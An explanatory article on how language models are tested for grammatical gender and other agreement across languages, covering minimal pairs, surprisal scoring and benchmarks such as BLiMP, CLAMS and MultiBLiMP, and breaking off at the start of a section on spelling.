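# Testing the grammar of language models across languages with grammatical gender

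## What is grammatical gender, and how can a language model be tested on it?

Grammatical gender is a system that sorts a language's nouns into classes, which affect the form of other words. French has two classes, masculine and feminine, so "the book" is *le livre* but "the table" is *la table*. German and Russian have a third, the neuter. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how probable different sequences of words are. Nobody gives it a list of feminine nouns or the rule for using them, but researchers can test how much of the system it has learned by checking which of two nearly identical sentences it assigns the higher probability. They developed this method on English, which has almost no gender agreement, and adapting it to languages that do have it takes much more than translating the sentences.

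### Gender belongs to the noun

In *Number of Genders*, Corbett counts a language as having a gender system only if other words change form depending on the noun they go with. His example is Russian, where the verb "lay" is *ležal* after *žurnal* ("magazine"), *ležala* after *kniga* ("book") and *ležalo* after *pis'mo* ("letter"). Number, case and sentence structure stay the same, so only the noun can account for the change. By this criterion, somewhat over half of the 256 languages in Corbett's sample have no gender. Fifty have two genders, 26 have three, 12 have four, and 24 have five or more.

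Most of the large gender systems are in the Niger-Congo family of Africa, which includes Swahili and the other Bantu languages. Linguists who describe these languages usually say "noun class" rather than "gender", often with no real difference in meaning. The counts differ because an older tradition in Bantu studies puts a noun's singular and plural forms in separate classes, which gives around twenty, while Corbett groups the two forms together and gets seven to ten.

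Gender and number both belong to the noun, but Kibort's *Typology of grammatical features* points out that a noun's gender is typically fixed, while its number is selected from a set of options. A French speaker can choose between singular and plural for *table*, but the word is always feminine. French spelling usually marks the plural on the noun itself with an *-s*, whereas nothing in the letters of *table* shows that it is feminine (*livre* also ends in *-e* and is masculine). A language model therefore has to learn the gender from the words that accompany *table* elsewhere in its training text.

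A noun's gender can be partly predicted from its meaning and form. According to Kibort and Corbett's *Gender*, every known gender system depends to some degree on meaning, and many also have rules based on the noun's form. In Russian, the set of endings a noun takes determines its gender in most cases where the noun does not denote a male or female being. When form and meaning conflict, meaning determines the gender. For example, *djadja* ("uncle") is masculine even though it ends in *-a* like a typical feminine noun.

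Grammatical gender is different from sex. Words for men are mostly masculine and words for women mostly feminine, but French *table* is feminine though a table has no sex, and German *Mädchen* ("girl") is neuter because all diminutives in *-chen* are. A language can also have words for the sexes without having gender. Corbett cites Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, which has separate words for "boy" and "girl" but no other words that change to match them. English is a marginal case because its only gendered forms are pronouns, which follow the sex of the person (or, occasionally, a speaker's habit of calling a ship *she*). A test of whether a model continues *the nurse* with *she* therefore measures what the model has learned about people rather than its grammar, which can be tested with a noun like *la table*.

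### Agreement and where it shows

In agreement, one word's form matches the gender, number or person of another. Linguists call the word that sets the feature the controller and the word that has to match it the target. In *la robe est bleue* ("the dress is blue"), the noun *robe* is the controller, and the article *la* and the adjective *bleue* are targets. Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, list four kinds of target common across languages: determiners (articles and words like "this"), adjectives inside the noun phrase, adjectives that follow a verb such as "is", and verbs. Languages differ in which targets show gender. French has all four kinds, but its present-tense verbs don't mark their subject's gender.

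| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Article | German *der Tisch*, *die Lampe*, *das Buch* ("the table", "the lamp", "the book") |
| Adjective | French *le sac est bleu*, *la robe est bleue* ("the bag is blue", "the dress is blue") |
| Participle | French *le sac est tombé*, *la robe est tombée* ("the bag fell", "the dress fell") |
| Past-tense verb | Russian *žurnal ležal*, *kniga ležala*, *pis'mo ležalo* ("the magazine lay", "the book lay", "the letter lay") |
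| Pronoun | German *er* for *der Tisch*, *sie* for *die Lampe*, *es* for *das Buch* |

Real sentences usually contain nouns other than the controller. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* by Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022) gives the example *la robe avec le sac est bleue* ("the dress with the bag is blue"), where the masculine *sac* stands between the feminine *robe* and its adjective. An attractor is a noun like *sac* that is near the target but differs from the controller in gender or number. A model that matched the adjective to the nearest noun would wrongly prefer *bleu*. Attractors are therefore the standard way to test whether a model uses sentence structure or proximity.

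Syncretism, the use of one form for several feature values, makes gender harder to test. The Surrey Syncretism Database documents it in 30 languages. The German definite article is an especially clear example. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) lists its six singular forms, which cover twelve combinations of three genders and four cases. *Der* is the masculine nominative but also the feminine dative and genitive, so a reader who sees *der* cannot tell the gender without knowing the case. In French, the adjective *rouge* ("red") has the same form in both genders, which makes it useless as a test target because a model that got the noun's gender wrong would still produce the right word.

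Syncretism can also help test designers. The plural article *les* is the same for both genders, so Sukumaran and colleagues ran plural sentences alongside singular ones to remove the clue that *le* or *la* gives, leaving only the noun itself as a clue.

### The models

Most of these tests concern two architectures, the LSTM and the transformer. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent neural network that reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward. When it reaches the adjective in *la robe avec le sac est bleue*, that memory must still hold some trace of *robe*. A transformer relates words to each other directly, rather than through a carried memory, using attention, a mechanism that weighs how much each word should count. Transformers are the dominant kind of language model as of 2026, according to *The Grammar of Transformers* by Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and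 Boleda (2026), a review of 337 articles on what such models know about syntax.

Many models of either kind work from left to right, assigning a probability to every possible next word given the text so far. A masked language model, of which BERT is the best known, is a transformer that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. This difference matters for gender because a German article comes before its noun, so a left-to-right model often has too little context to predict whether the article should be *der* or *die*. To study articles in such models, Drechsel and colleagues had to add a classifier that uses the words on both sides. A French adjective after *est* doesn't pose this problem, because the noun comes before it.

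### The minimal-pair test

Developers traditionally judge a language model by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts unseen text on average. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, explain that perplexity is a poor guide to a model's grammar because most sentences are simple and most words are easy to predict from their neighbours. The average therefore mainly reflects how well a model predicts common phrases and plausible topics. They cite an experiment in which a model built on attention alone had slightly better perplexity than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult subject-verb agreement.

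Minimal pairs avoid this problem. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one way, which makes one grammatical and the other not. The approach borrows from psycholinguistics. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) describes how experimenters in that field keep the words and structure of a sentence as constant as they can and vary only the feature they are studying.

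*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) set the pattern for testing neural networks on grammar, using English number agreement. After *The keys to the cabinet*, a model that has learned the rule should give *are* a higher probability than *is*, despite the singular attractor *cabinet*. Linzen and colleagues took their sentences from Wikipedia. An LSTM trained specifically to predict the number of the coming verb was wrong in 0.83% of cases. One trained only to predict the next word was wrong in 6.78%, and it did worse than chance on the sentences with the most attractors. They concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to learn this kind of dependency, though results from later, larger models have largely superseded that conclusion.

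Because hard sentences are rare in ordinary text, Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 pairs of English sentences from templates. One pair is *The farmer near the parents smiles* and *The farmer near the parents smile*. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences instead of single verbs, which allowed them to include rules that involve more than one word. They did not require grammatical sentences to have probabilities above a fixed threshold. No model could meet that requirement, because there are infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. The sentences being compared must also be closely matched for the test to be fair, since a long, correct sentence full of rare words will often be less probable than a short, wrong one.

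*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) turned the method into a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, in 12 categories that range from agreement to the placement of words like *ever*. An LSTM chose the acceptable sentence in 69.8% of the pairs, and GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, did so in 81.5%. Individual human judges agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time. On subject-verb agreement alone, GPT-2 scored 89.0% and the human judges 90.9%.

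### One pair, worked through

A French pair from *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models* by An, Qian and colleagues (2019) applies the method to gender. *Les dépenses sont importantes* ("The expenses are large") is grammatical, while *Les dépenses sont importants*, with a masculine adjective, is not. The article *les* is the same for both genders, the verb *sont* does not mark gender, and both adjectives are plural, so the only reason to prefer the first sentence is that *dépense* is feminine.

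An and colleagues measure the preference in surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

S(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A less expected word has a higher surprisal. Suppose that after *Les dépenses sont* a model gives *importantes* a probability of 0.03 and *importants* a probability of 0.01. The surprisal of the feminine form is then −log₂ 0.03, about 5.06 bits, and that of the masculine form is −log₂ 0.01, about 6.64 bits. The difference is log₂(0.03/0.01) = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits in favour of the feminine. Each bit represents a factor of two, so a difference of 1.58 bits means that the feminine form is about three times as probable. The other 96% of the probability goes to words such as *élevées* ("high") and doesn't affect the comparison.

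Comparing whole sentences would give nearly the same answer here. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The two sentences are identical up to the adjective, so the probabilities of the earlier words cancel, and only the adjective and the words after it can make a difference.

The model has passed this one pair. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence gets the higher score, so a model that passes 870 of 1,000 pairs has an accuracy of 87%. Accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the gap between the two scores, so a pair scored 0.03 and 0.01 counts the same as one scored 0.03 and 0.029. Researchers have devised several other scoring methods, some of which take the gap into account.

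Chance is 50% because each item offers two options. Scores from random guessing vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n for n pairs, which is 5 percentage points for 100 pairs and about 1.6 for 1,000. A score of 54% is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the rule if the test has 100 pairs, but stronger evidence if it has 1,000.

A model can also score 50% without choosing at random. An and colleagues pair their feminine sentences with masculine ones such as *Les coûts sont importants* ("The costs are large"). A model that always favoured the masculine adjective would get every masculine sentence right and every feminine one wrong. Something like this seems to have happened in their experiment, where the preferences of three of the four French models did not shift reliably with the noun's gender. If a test contains more masculine than feminine controllers, a model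 that always favours the masculine scores above 50%. Similarly, 68% of the subjects in the English corpus of Linzen and colleagues were singular, so a model that always guessed "singular" would have been right that often. Attractors can lower a score instead, because a model that copies the last noun scores zero on items where that noun always has the wrong gender or number.

### What English leaves out

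English has no counterpart to *importantes* and *importants*. The words *blue* and *fell* have the same form whether they describe a dress or a bag. Bacon and Regier note that English agreement is confined to verbs and to demonstratives such as *this* and *these*, and involves only number. BLiMP's pairs for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement likewise test number. Gender enters through reflexive pronouns such as *himself* and *herself*, for which Warstadt and colleagues relied on stereotyped pairings of first names with a gender, so these pairs draw on knowledge of what people are called.

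So the English results, though good, don't show whether a model has stored an arbitrary property of thousands of nouns and can apply it to other words in the sentence. Graichen and colleagues found median accuracies above 85% for every agreement category of BLiMP across the transformers in their review. Of the articles they reviewed, 69% dealt with English alone and 91% included it.

A test in a gendered language measures gender agreement only if its items have target words whose form depends on gender. Sukumaran and colleagues also tested their French LSTM on pairs like *les pilotes retournent* and *les pilotes retourne* ("the pilots return"), which test number agreement, as the English ones do. *GRUFF* (2026), a German test of gender agreement, reports that current models were near-perfect at matching traditional pronouns to nouns. For recently coined pronouns such as *xier*, agreement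 was close to zero unless the context had already introduced the pronoun.

The test items also have to follow the grammar of each language. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses sentences in several languages in which a pronoun must match the gender of a name. English past-tense verbs don't change with the subject's gender, but the verbs in the Russian sentences do, from *ходил* ("walked", masculine) to *ходила* (feminine), so the verb already shows the gender before the model reaches the pronoun.

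## How are grammar tests built for many languages at once?

Several teams of linguists have written minimal pairs for their own language by hand. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), for example, has about ten hand-written Romanian pairs per construction, and 50 to 56 native speakers judged each item. But each new language needs a new team, and separate teams tend to choose different constructions and write them in different ways. Comparing a model's grammar in French and Russian requires a procedure that works in both languages.

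Four procedures for building these tests differ in where the sentences come from and in how the designers make sure that the sentence meant to be wrong is ungrammatical. One group wrote small grammars that generate sentences. The other three took real sentences from Universal Dependencies (UD), a collection of treebanks (sets of sentences annotated for grammar). UD uses one annotation scheme for all its languages. The scheme marks each word's part of speech and features, such as feminine or plural, and links related words, such as a subject and its verb.

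### Real sentences with the meaning removed

A model can often choose the right verb form without using grammar. In *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, it may prefer the plural *bark* only because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this help by replacing the meaningful words of real sentences with random ones. The title alludes to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense.

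One method started from the Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian treebanks. A program collected pairs of linked words with at least three other words between them and grouped the pairs into constructions by part of speech. It kept a construction only if the two words agreed in number in every annotated instance and the treebank had at least ten singular and ten plural instances. English subjects and verbs pass this filter, but verbs and their objects fail it because a singular verb can take a plural object. Using only the annotation, without a linguist's list, the program found 2 agreeing constructions in English, 8 in Italian, 18 in Hebrew and 21 in Russian.

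Some of these constructions link words other than a subject and its verb. One Italian construction links an article to its noun, with adjectives in between, and another links two verbs joined by "and". The model always has to predict the later of the two linked words, even though that word may be the noun that sets the number.

For each original sentence, the program then made nine nonsense versions. It replaced every noun, verb, adjective, adverb and numeral with a random word from the treebank that had the same part of speech and grammatical features, but kept the articles, pronouns and prepositions. *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. The model reads the sentence up to the last word, and the test compares the probabilities it gives to *finds* and *find*. The meaning of the preceding words doesn't favour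 either form, but the grammar requires the singular.

The test measures only number agreement, which Gulordava and colleagues chose because it is the one agreement feature visible in all four languages. Each replacement word has the same grammatical features as the original, so an Italian feminine noun is replaced by another feminine noun. The two forms that the model chooses between differ only in number, so the comparison does not involve gender.

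Replacing words at random can create flawed test sentences. The program ignores which words can go together, so it produces phrases like *stays the shuttle*, although *stay* does not normally take an object of this kind. It also creates sentences with two possible readings. In the Italian *orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale* ("truly pedestrian orchard of rules"), the intended adjective is singular, to match *orto* ("orchard"). But the plural *pedonali* is just as grammatical if it describes the rules, and both the model and the human participants preferred it. Italian speakers recruited online chose the intended form in 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones. If a model also does worse on the nonsense sentences, some of the drop may come from flawed items rather than from a reliance on meaning.

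The filters also left only 442 sentences in Russian, 373 in Hebrew, 119 in Italian and 41 in English, not counting the nonsense versions. With 41 sentences, scores from random guessing have a standard deviation of almost 8 percentage points. The designers did not balance singular and plural answers. A baseline that always picks the more frequent of the two forms gets 63.1% of the Hebrew nonsense sentences right but only 42.5% of the English ones.

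### Sentences generated by small grammars

*Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues, 2020) presents CLAMS (Cross-Linguistic Assessment of Models on Syntax), a test suite that adds French, German, Hebrew and Russian versions to Marvin and Linzen's English agreement sentences. Like Marvin and Linzen, Mueller and colleagues wrote their sentences instead of collecting them, which avoids many of the accidental clues to the right answer that real sentences contain.

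They generate the sentences with what they call attribute-varying grammars. Such a grammar consists of a sentence pattern, a list of words labelled with attributes such as "first person" or "singular", and an instruction that names the word to vary. Their example uses the French verb *penser* ("to think"). In plain words, the grammar has six lines:

| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Word to vary | the verb, in any form |
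| Sentence pattern | *je* ("I") + a verb in the first person singular |
| Verb, first person singular | *pense* |
| Verb, second person singular | *penses* |
| Verb, first person plural | *pensons* |
| Verb, second person plural | *pensez* |

The program puts each of the four verb forms after *je* and compares its attributes with the pattern. It labels *je pense* grammatical because it matches the pattern, and labels *je penses*, *je pensons* and *je pensez* ungrammatical. Each ungrammatical sentence forms a minimal pair with *je pense*. The pair with *je penses* tests person, the pair with *je pensons* tests number, and the pair with *je pensez* tests both. If the designer changes the first line to allow only first-person verbs, the program generates just *je pense* and *je pensons*, which test only number.

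The pattern has a fixed number of slots, so the program can list every sentence the pattern allows. A grammar that lets a clause contain another of the same kind would generate infinitely many sentences.

The attributes can be any labels, so the notation would work for gender too. A pattern such as *la robe est* + a feminine adjective, with *bleue* labelled feminine and *bleu* masculine, would produce a gender pair. CLAMS has no such pairs. Its sentences contrast only third-person singular verbs (or, in Russian, sometimes adjectives that serve as the predicate) with third-person plural ones, in seven constructions:

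| Construction | French example | Wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | *Le pilote **parle*** ("The pilot talks") | *parlent* |
| Short coordination of verb phrases | *Les directeurs parlent et **déménagent*** ("The directors talk and move") | *déménage* |
| Long coordination of verb phrases | *L'agriculteur écrit dans un journal tous les jours et **préfère** …* ("The farmer writes in a journal every day and prefers …") | *préfèrent* |
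| Across a prepositional phrase | *Les clients devant l'adjoint **sont** vieux* ("The clients in front of the deputy are old") | *est* |
| Across a subject relative clause | *Les chirurgiens qui détestent le garde **retournent*** ("The surgeons who hate the guard return") | *retourne* |
| Within an object relative clause | *Les professeurs que le chef **admire** parlent* ("The professors whom the boss admires talk") | *admirent* |
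| Across an object relative clause | *Les professeurs que le chef admire **parlent*** ("The professors whom the boss admires talk") | *parle* |

This method lets researchers choose which agreement to test. The last two rows use the same sentence, but one tests whether the model matches *admire* to *chef* and the other whether it matches *parlent* to *professeurs*. A researcher would need a very large treebank to find enough sentences with this structure in five languages. Since the test sentences are newly made, a model cannot have memorized them from its training text.

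Native or fluent speakers with training in linguistics wrote the grammars, and native speakers checked the German one, whose author was not a native speaker. The researchers had to drop constructions that the five languages did not share. English can leave out the relative pronoun, as in *the author the farmers like*, but the other four cannot. English distinguishes *himself* from *themselves*, whereas French *se* and German *sich* are the same in the singular and the plural, so they cannot be used to test whether the model has the right number. Mueller and colleagues also dropped negative polarity items, words like *ever* that normally need a negative or a question around them, because their use varies so much between languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026) has since tested polarity items in many languages, but its coverage is very uneven, with 1,771 pairs in Dutch and 47 in Icelandic.

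Four of the five CLAMS languages have grammatical gender, but the designers tried to keep it out of the test. They used only animate nouns, such as *farmer* and *surgeon*, in the sentences for their LSTMs. Preliminary experiments had suggested that the gender of inanimate nouns affects a model's performance, which would have made the results on number agreement harder to interpret. Hebrew also posed a practical problem, because the models' vocabulary rarely contained all the gendered verb forms the sentences would have needed.

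CLAMS is much larger than the treebank test. In English it has 140 pairs for simple agreement and 16,800 for agreement across a prepositional phrase. But the pairs recombine a limited stock of nouns, verbs and prepositions, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated sentences would. Some models can also be tested on only part of the set. Multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in many languages, processes text as subword tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Mueller and colleagues tested it by hiding the verb, and they skipped every pair in which either verb form was missing from its vocabulary. For agreement across a subject relative clause in French, this left 1,600 pairs, compared with 11,200 for the LSTMs. For agreement within an object relative clause, it left none in any language except English.

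Small details can affect accuracy even in such controlled sentences. The original sentences began with a lower-case letter. When the researchers capitalized it, the average accuracy of the single-language LSTMs rose by about 7 percentage points in French and fell by about 1 in German. One explanation is that a capitalized *The* or *Les* marks the start of a sentence, where the next noun is usually the subject.

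### Hidden nouns in 26 languages

Bacon and Regier went back to real sentences but covered much more than subject-verb agreement. They searched the UD treebanks for their four kinds of target, each of which agrees with a noun or pronoun in number, gender, case or person. This gave them 980,889 fill-in-the-blank examples in 26 languages.

| Word that agrees with the noun | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adjective inside the noun phrase | 351,300 |
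| Determiner | 349,073 |
| Verb | 253,820 |
| Adjective after a verb such as "is" | 26,696 |

A program first picked out the linked word pairs and removed those whose annotated features conflicted, since these were probably annotation errors. Bacon and Regier then consulted a reference grammar of each language to see which of the four types of agreement the language has. As a result, they removed another 8% of the examples, such as supposed agreement between English subjects and adjectives.

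Bacon and Regier hid the noun, whereas most tests hide or predict the word that has to match it. In their French example, *Les clés de la porte sont cassées* ("The keys to the door are broken"), BERT sees the sentence without *clés* and assigns a probability to every word that could fill the gap. Since the hidden word is always a noun or pronoun, they could use the same candidate words for all four types of agreement. They took the candidates' features from UD and from UniMorph, a multilingual database that lists word forms with their dictionary forms and grammatical features.

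An earlier study by Yoav Goldberg had compared just two forms of one word, such as *dogs* and *dog*. A model could pass that test because one form is more common or suits the meaning better. Bacon and Regier compared two whole groups of words instead. In the French example, the fitting words are all the feminine plural nouns, and the others are nouns that differ in at least one feature, such as the singular *clé* or the masculine plural *murs* ("walls"). BERT passes if

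average P(fitting words) > average P(other words)

The average example involved 1,468 candidate words, and the researchers ignored examples with fewer than ten words in either group.

Averaging over many words makes the result depend less on any one word's frequency, but it can also make the test lenient. Suppose that 300 of the 1,468 candidates fit and 1,168 do not. If BERT gives the fitting words a total probability of 0.4 and the others a total of 0.5, the averages are about 0.0013 and 0.0004. BERT passes easily, although it gives more total probability to words with the wrong features. Most of the 0.4 could even come from a single noun made likely by the sentence's topic.

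BERT passed 94.3% of the examples. It scored above 90% for each of the four types of agreement and did best on determiners and adjectives inside the noun phrase. Those two types make up 71% of the examples, so the overall figure mostly reflects agreement between words that are close together. Accuracy fell slightly as the distance between the agreeing words grew and as more nouns with different features appeared in the sentence.

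The 94.3% also combines gender with other kinds of agreement. A French noun that fits must have the right gender and number, and in other languages case or person may count as well, so an error does not show which feature BERT got wrong. Some of the 26 languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, have no grammatical gender.

Hiding the noun also leaves other clues to its features in the sentence. In *Les clés de la porte sont cassées*, the article *les* shows that the missing noun is plural, so BERT can get the number right without using *cassées*. In a singular sentence, *le* or *la* would also reveal the gender. Bacon and Regier acknowledged the problem and planned to run the test twice, hiding first the noun and then the agreeing word.

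BERT scored above 60% in every language and above 90% in most, but the authors warn that comparing scores across languages is unfair. They used the same method for every language but different sentences, and the Basque ones may be harder than the Portuguese ones. The amount of data also varies, from 144,458 examples in Russian to 1,434 in Armenian. They tested English with a BERT trained only on English, and the other 25 languages with multilingual BERT.

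### Automatic minimal pairs in 101 languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025; published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026) returned to minimal pairs and automated every step of making them. The pairs test whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects in number, person or gender. For example, the French sentence *ma mère est partie* ("my mother has left") pairs with the ungrammatical *ma mère est parti*, which has a masculine participle.

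**Finding the subject and the verb.** The program looks in the treebank for a noun that UD links to a verb as its subject. Here it finds the subject *mère*, the participle *partie* and the auxiliary verb *est*. UD marks *partie* as a feminine singular participle, which distinguishes it from the noun *partie* ("part"). The program skips sentences with typos, foreign words or false starts. It also skips subjects made of nouns joined by a word like "and", because those nouns may differ in gender or number. Jumelet and colleagues had already excluded some treebanks, including treebanks of spoken French.

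The program checks that the language has this kind of agreement by counting how often subjects and participles match in the treebanks.

**Making the wrong form.** Next, the program looks up *partie* and finds that it is the feminine singular past participle of *partir*. It then searches for a form of the same verb that differs only in gender, and replaces *partie* with the result, *parti*. In a language with three genders, one sentence can yield two wrong versions. The program could also use the same French sentence to make a pair that tests number, by changing *est* to the plural *sont*.

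UniMorph could not supply all the forms because it shares only 81 languages with UD. Jumelet and colleagues therefore built an additional word list of 4.2 million entries in 142 languages from the UD treebanks. They discarded the much rarer form as a probable error when the annotation gave two forms where there should be one.

The last check at this stage is for syncretism, where a word has the same form for different grammatical values. Jumelet and colleagues give the example of *the deer walks* and *the deer walk*, which are both correct because *deer* can be singular or plural. A French gender pair built on *l'élève* ("the pupil") would have the same problem, because the pupil may be a boy or a girl and both *parti* and *partie* would be grammatical. A pair built on *mère* ("mother") avoids it because *mère* is always feminine, so *ma mère est parti* is always wrong.

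**Balancing the sample.** By this point the program has generated 1.4 million pairs, many of them with the same common words. It keeps at most 100 for each condition, such as feminine participles changed to masculine ones after a subject that comes first. Instead of drawing these 100 purely at random, it gives unusual pairs a better chance. It considers five properties: the subject's form, the verb's form, the distance between them, whether all the words in between that carry the relevant feature match the subject, and whether they all conflict with it. If P(x₁), P(x₂) and so on are the shares of pairs that have each of a pair's properties, then the chance of drawing that pair is

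Q(x) ∝ 1 / (P(x₁) × P(x₂) × …)

Suppose *mère* is the subject of 5% of the pairs in a condition and another noun is the subject of 0.5%. If two pairs are otherwise alike, the one with the rarer noun is ten times as likely to be sampled. This weighting keeps a few frequent words from dominating the test and increases the share of harder sentences, such as those with attractors.

The final benchmark has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. The next table shows how many languages have at least ten pairs of each kind. Finite verbs are forms such as *est* that can be the main verb of a sentence, unlike a participle such as *partie*.

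| Feature tested | Languages with finite-verb pairs | Languages with participle pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 90 | 35 |
| Person | 87 | 3 |
| Gender | 34 | 26 |

At least 41 of the 101 languages therefore have fewer than ten gender pairs of either kind. Some languages with gender are not tested on it because the program ignores articles and adjectives inside the noun phrase. German shows gender in *der Tisch* and *die Lampe*, but its verbs never change with the subject's gender, and neither do its participles in sentences like *die Lampe ist gefallen* ("the lamp has fallen"). The German score on MultiBLiMP therefore measures only number and person agreement. Even after balancing, the languages have different numbers of pairs, with 8,832 in Russian, 2,548 in French and 39 in Macedonian.

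Jumelet and colleagues covered too many languages to have people judge every pair, so they made spot checks and corrected individual languages after experts commented. Some pairs still don't test what their label indicates. A Spanish pair labelled as number agreement between subject and participle contrasts *ha colaborado* ("has collaborated") with *ha colaborados*. The second form is wrong whether the subject is singular or plural, because a Spanish participle after *haber* ("to have") never changes. A model can therefore pass by learning that this participle always ends in *-o*, without matching it to the subject.

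Real sentences also contain other clues to the right answer. In *ma mère est partie* ("my mother left"), the word *ma* ("my") is feminine and *mère* refers to a woman. A model could use either clue to choose *partie* without having stored the gender of an arbitrary noun. One French pair from the benchmark is harder. It contrasts *L'argent qui devait financer le film n'est jamais arrivé* ("The money that was supposed to finance the film never arrived") with the same sentence ending in the feminine *arrivée*. The article *l'* doesn't show the gender of *argent*, and money has no sex. But *film* is also masculine, so a model that matched the participle to the nearest noun would still choose correctly.

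## Why is it hard to make tests comparable across languages?

Scores of 90% in French and 80% in Russian show that a model has learned French agreement better only if the two tests cover the same rule and are about equally hard. Few pairs of tests meet both conditions, because languages differ in their rules and spelling, and in the texts and speakers available to test designers.

### Constructions without a counterpart

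A language may lack the construction being tested. Mueller and colleagues left reduced relative clauses out of CLAMS for this reason. They also left out English sentences like *The bankers knew the officer smiles*, which are possible only because English speakers can omit *that*.

A translated sentence sometimes tests a different part of grammar from the original. In *The author that the guards like injured himself*, the verb *injured* would be the same with a plural subject, so only the pronoun shows whether the model has the right number. The French version is *L'auteur que les gardes aiment s'est blessé*, and with a plural subject it ends in *se sont blessés*. The pronoun stays the same while the auxiliary and the participle change, so the French pair tests verb agreement.

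A test limited to constructions that all its languages share gets narrower with each language added. A test for a single language can cover that language's grammar in much more depth. *TurBLiMP* (Başar, Padovani and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 Turkish phenomena with 1,000 sentence pairs each, with special attention to flexible word order and to subordinate clauses formed by changing the shape of the verb. *BLiMP-RO* covers 50 Romanian phenomena, including the marker *pe* before some direct objects. But because the phenomena differ, average scores on the two tests measure different skills.

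A shared rule can be simple in one language and complex in another. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare models across languages, points out that Chinese verbs never change with their subject, while Swahili has about ten noun classes. The paper leaves open how to compare scores fairly when the rule differs so much.

Minimal pairs hide the effect of the number of genders because each pair compares only two forms. Suppose a model prefers the right form to any single wrong one 90% of the time in two languages, one with two genders and one with ten. Its accuracy on minimal pairs is 90% in both. In the language with two genders, there is only one wrong form, so the model also gets the gender right 90% of the time. In the language with ten, the right form has to beat nine wrong ones, which would happen only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the time if the errors were independent.

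### Agreement that holds only some of the time

In Turkish, *oğlanlar yürüyorlar* and *oğlanlar yürüyor* both mean "the boys are walking". The first verb is plural and the second is singular, and Jumelet and colleagues note that the singular is more common. A test that treated the singular verb as an error would penalize a model for preferring the more common of two correct sentences.

Agreement can also depend on word order. Dutch *jij doet* ("you do") becomes *doe jij* when the verb comes first, and *doe* is also the form for "I". A test pair that contrasts the two persons therefore works only when the subject comes first. An Arabic verb takes a plural form only when it follows its subject and the subject is human.

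In French, whether a participle agrees with the subject can depend on the auxiliary. It agrees in *elles sont montées* ("they went up", of women), which uses *être* ("to be"), but not in *elles ont monté*, which uses *avoir* ("to have"). A program that finds French participles and changes their gender therefore has to check the auxiliary.

### Detecting agreement by counting

Jumelet and colleagues needed a way to detect such exceptions in 101 languages. Existing databases of the world's languages were little help, because they record whether agreement is possible rather than whether it is compulsory. The team counted matches in the treebanks instead. If a language requires agreement, then for each feature value x, such as "plural",

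P(verb has value x | subject has value x, word order) ≈ 1

They calculated this probability separately for main verbs, auxiliaries and participles. Their figures for number agreement in Dutch and Turkish show the difference between a strict rule and an optional one:

| Subject | Word order | Dutch verbs that match | Turkish verbs that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Subject first | 0.989 | 0.161 |
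| Plural | Verb first | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Singular | Subject first | 0.988 | 0.975 |
| Singular | Verb first | 0.992 | 0.982 |

In Turkish, only 16.1% of verbs after a plural subject are plural, so the program makes no pairs from sentences with plural subjects. It can still use sentences with singular subjects, because their verbs are rarely plural.

A high match rate in a small treebank could be luck. The program therefore uses a binomial test to calculate how likely at least that many matches would be if the true rate were only 0.9. It accepts the rule if this probability is below 0.1. Suppose a treebank contains 20 feminine subjects with a participle, and all 20 participles are feminine. The probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the rule fails despite the perfect record. With no mismatches, the rule passes only if there are at least 22 subjects. With one mismatch, perhaps an annotation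 error, it passes only if there are at least 38.

The actual requirement is stricter because Jumelet and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests to limit false positives. With ten tests the threshold would be 0.01, and a perfect record would need 44 matches.

A second test checks whether the rate is reliably below 0.9, and if so, the program discards the condition. If neither test gives a clear result, the program labels the agreement "uncertain" and keeps the pairs. This affects gender in particular. The program confirmed agreement in only 22 of the 34 languages with gender pairs for finite verbs, compared with 25 of 26 for participles. In 14 of the benchmark's 101 languages, it confirmed no agreement of any kind, so a low score in those languages may mean that the supposed errors are not errors.

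The check can also confirm a rule that doesn't exist, because it separates sentences by word order but not by auxiliary. Spanish participles never change after *haber*, so singular subjects always appear with singular participles there, just as they would if the two agreed. This is probably how the faulty pair *ha colaborado* and *ha colaborados* entered the benchmark.

### Errors that spelling hides

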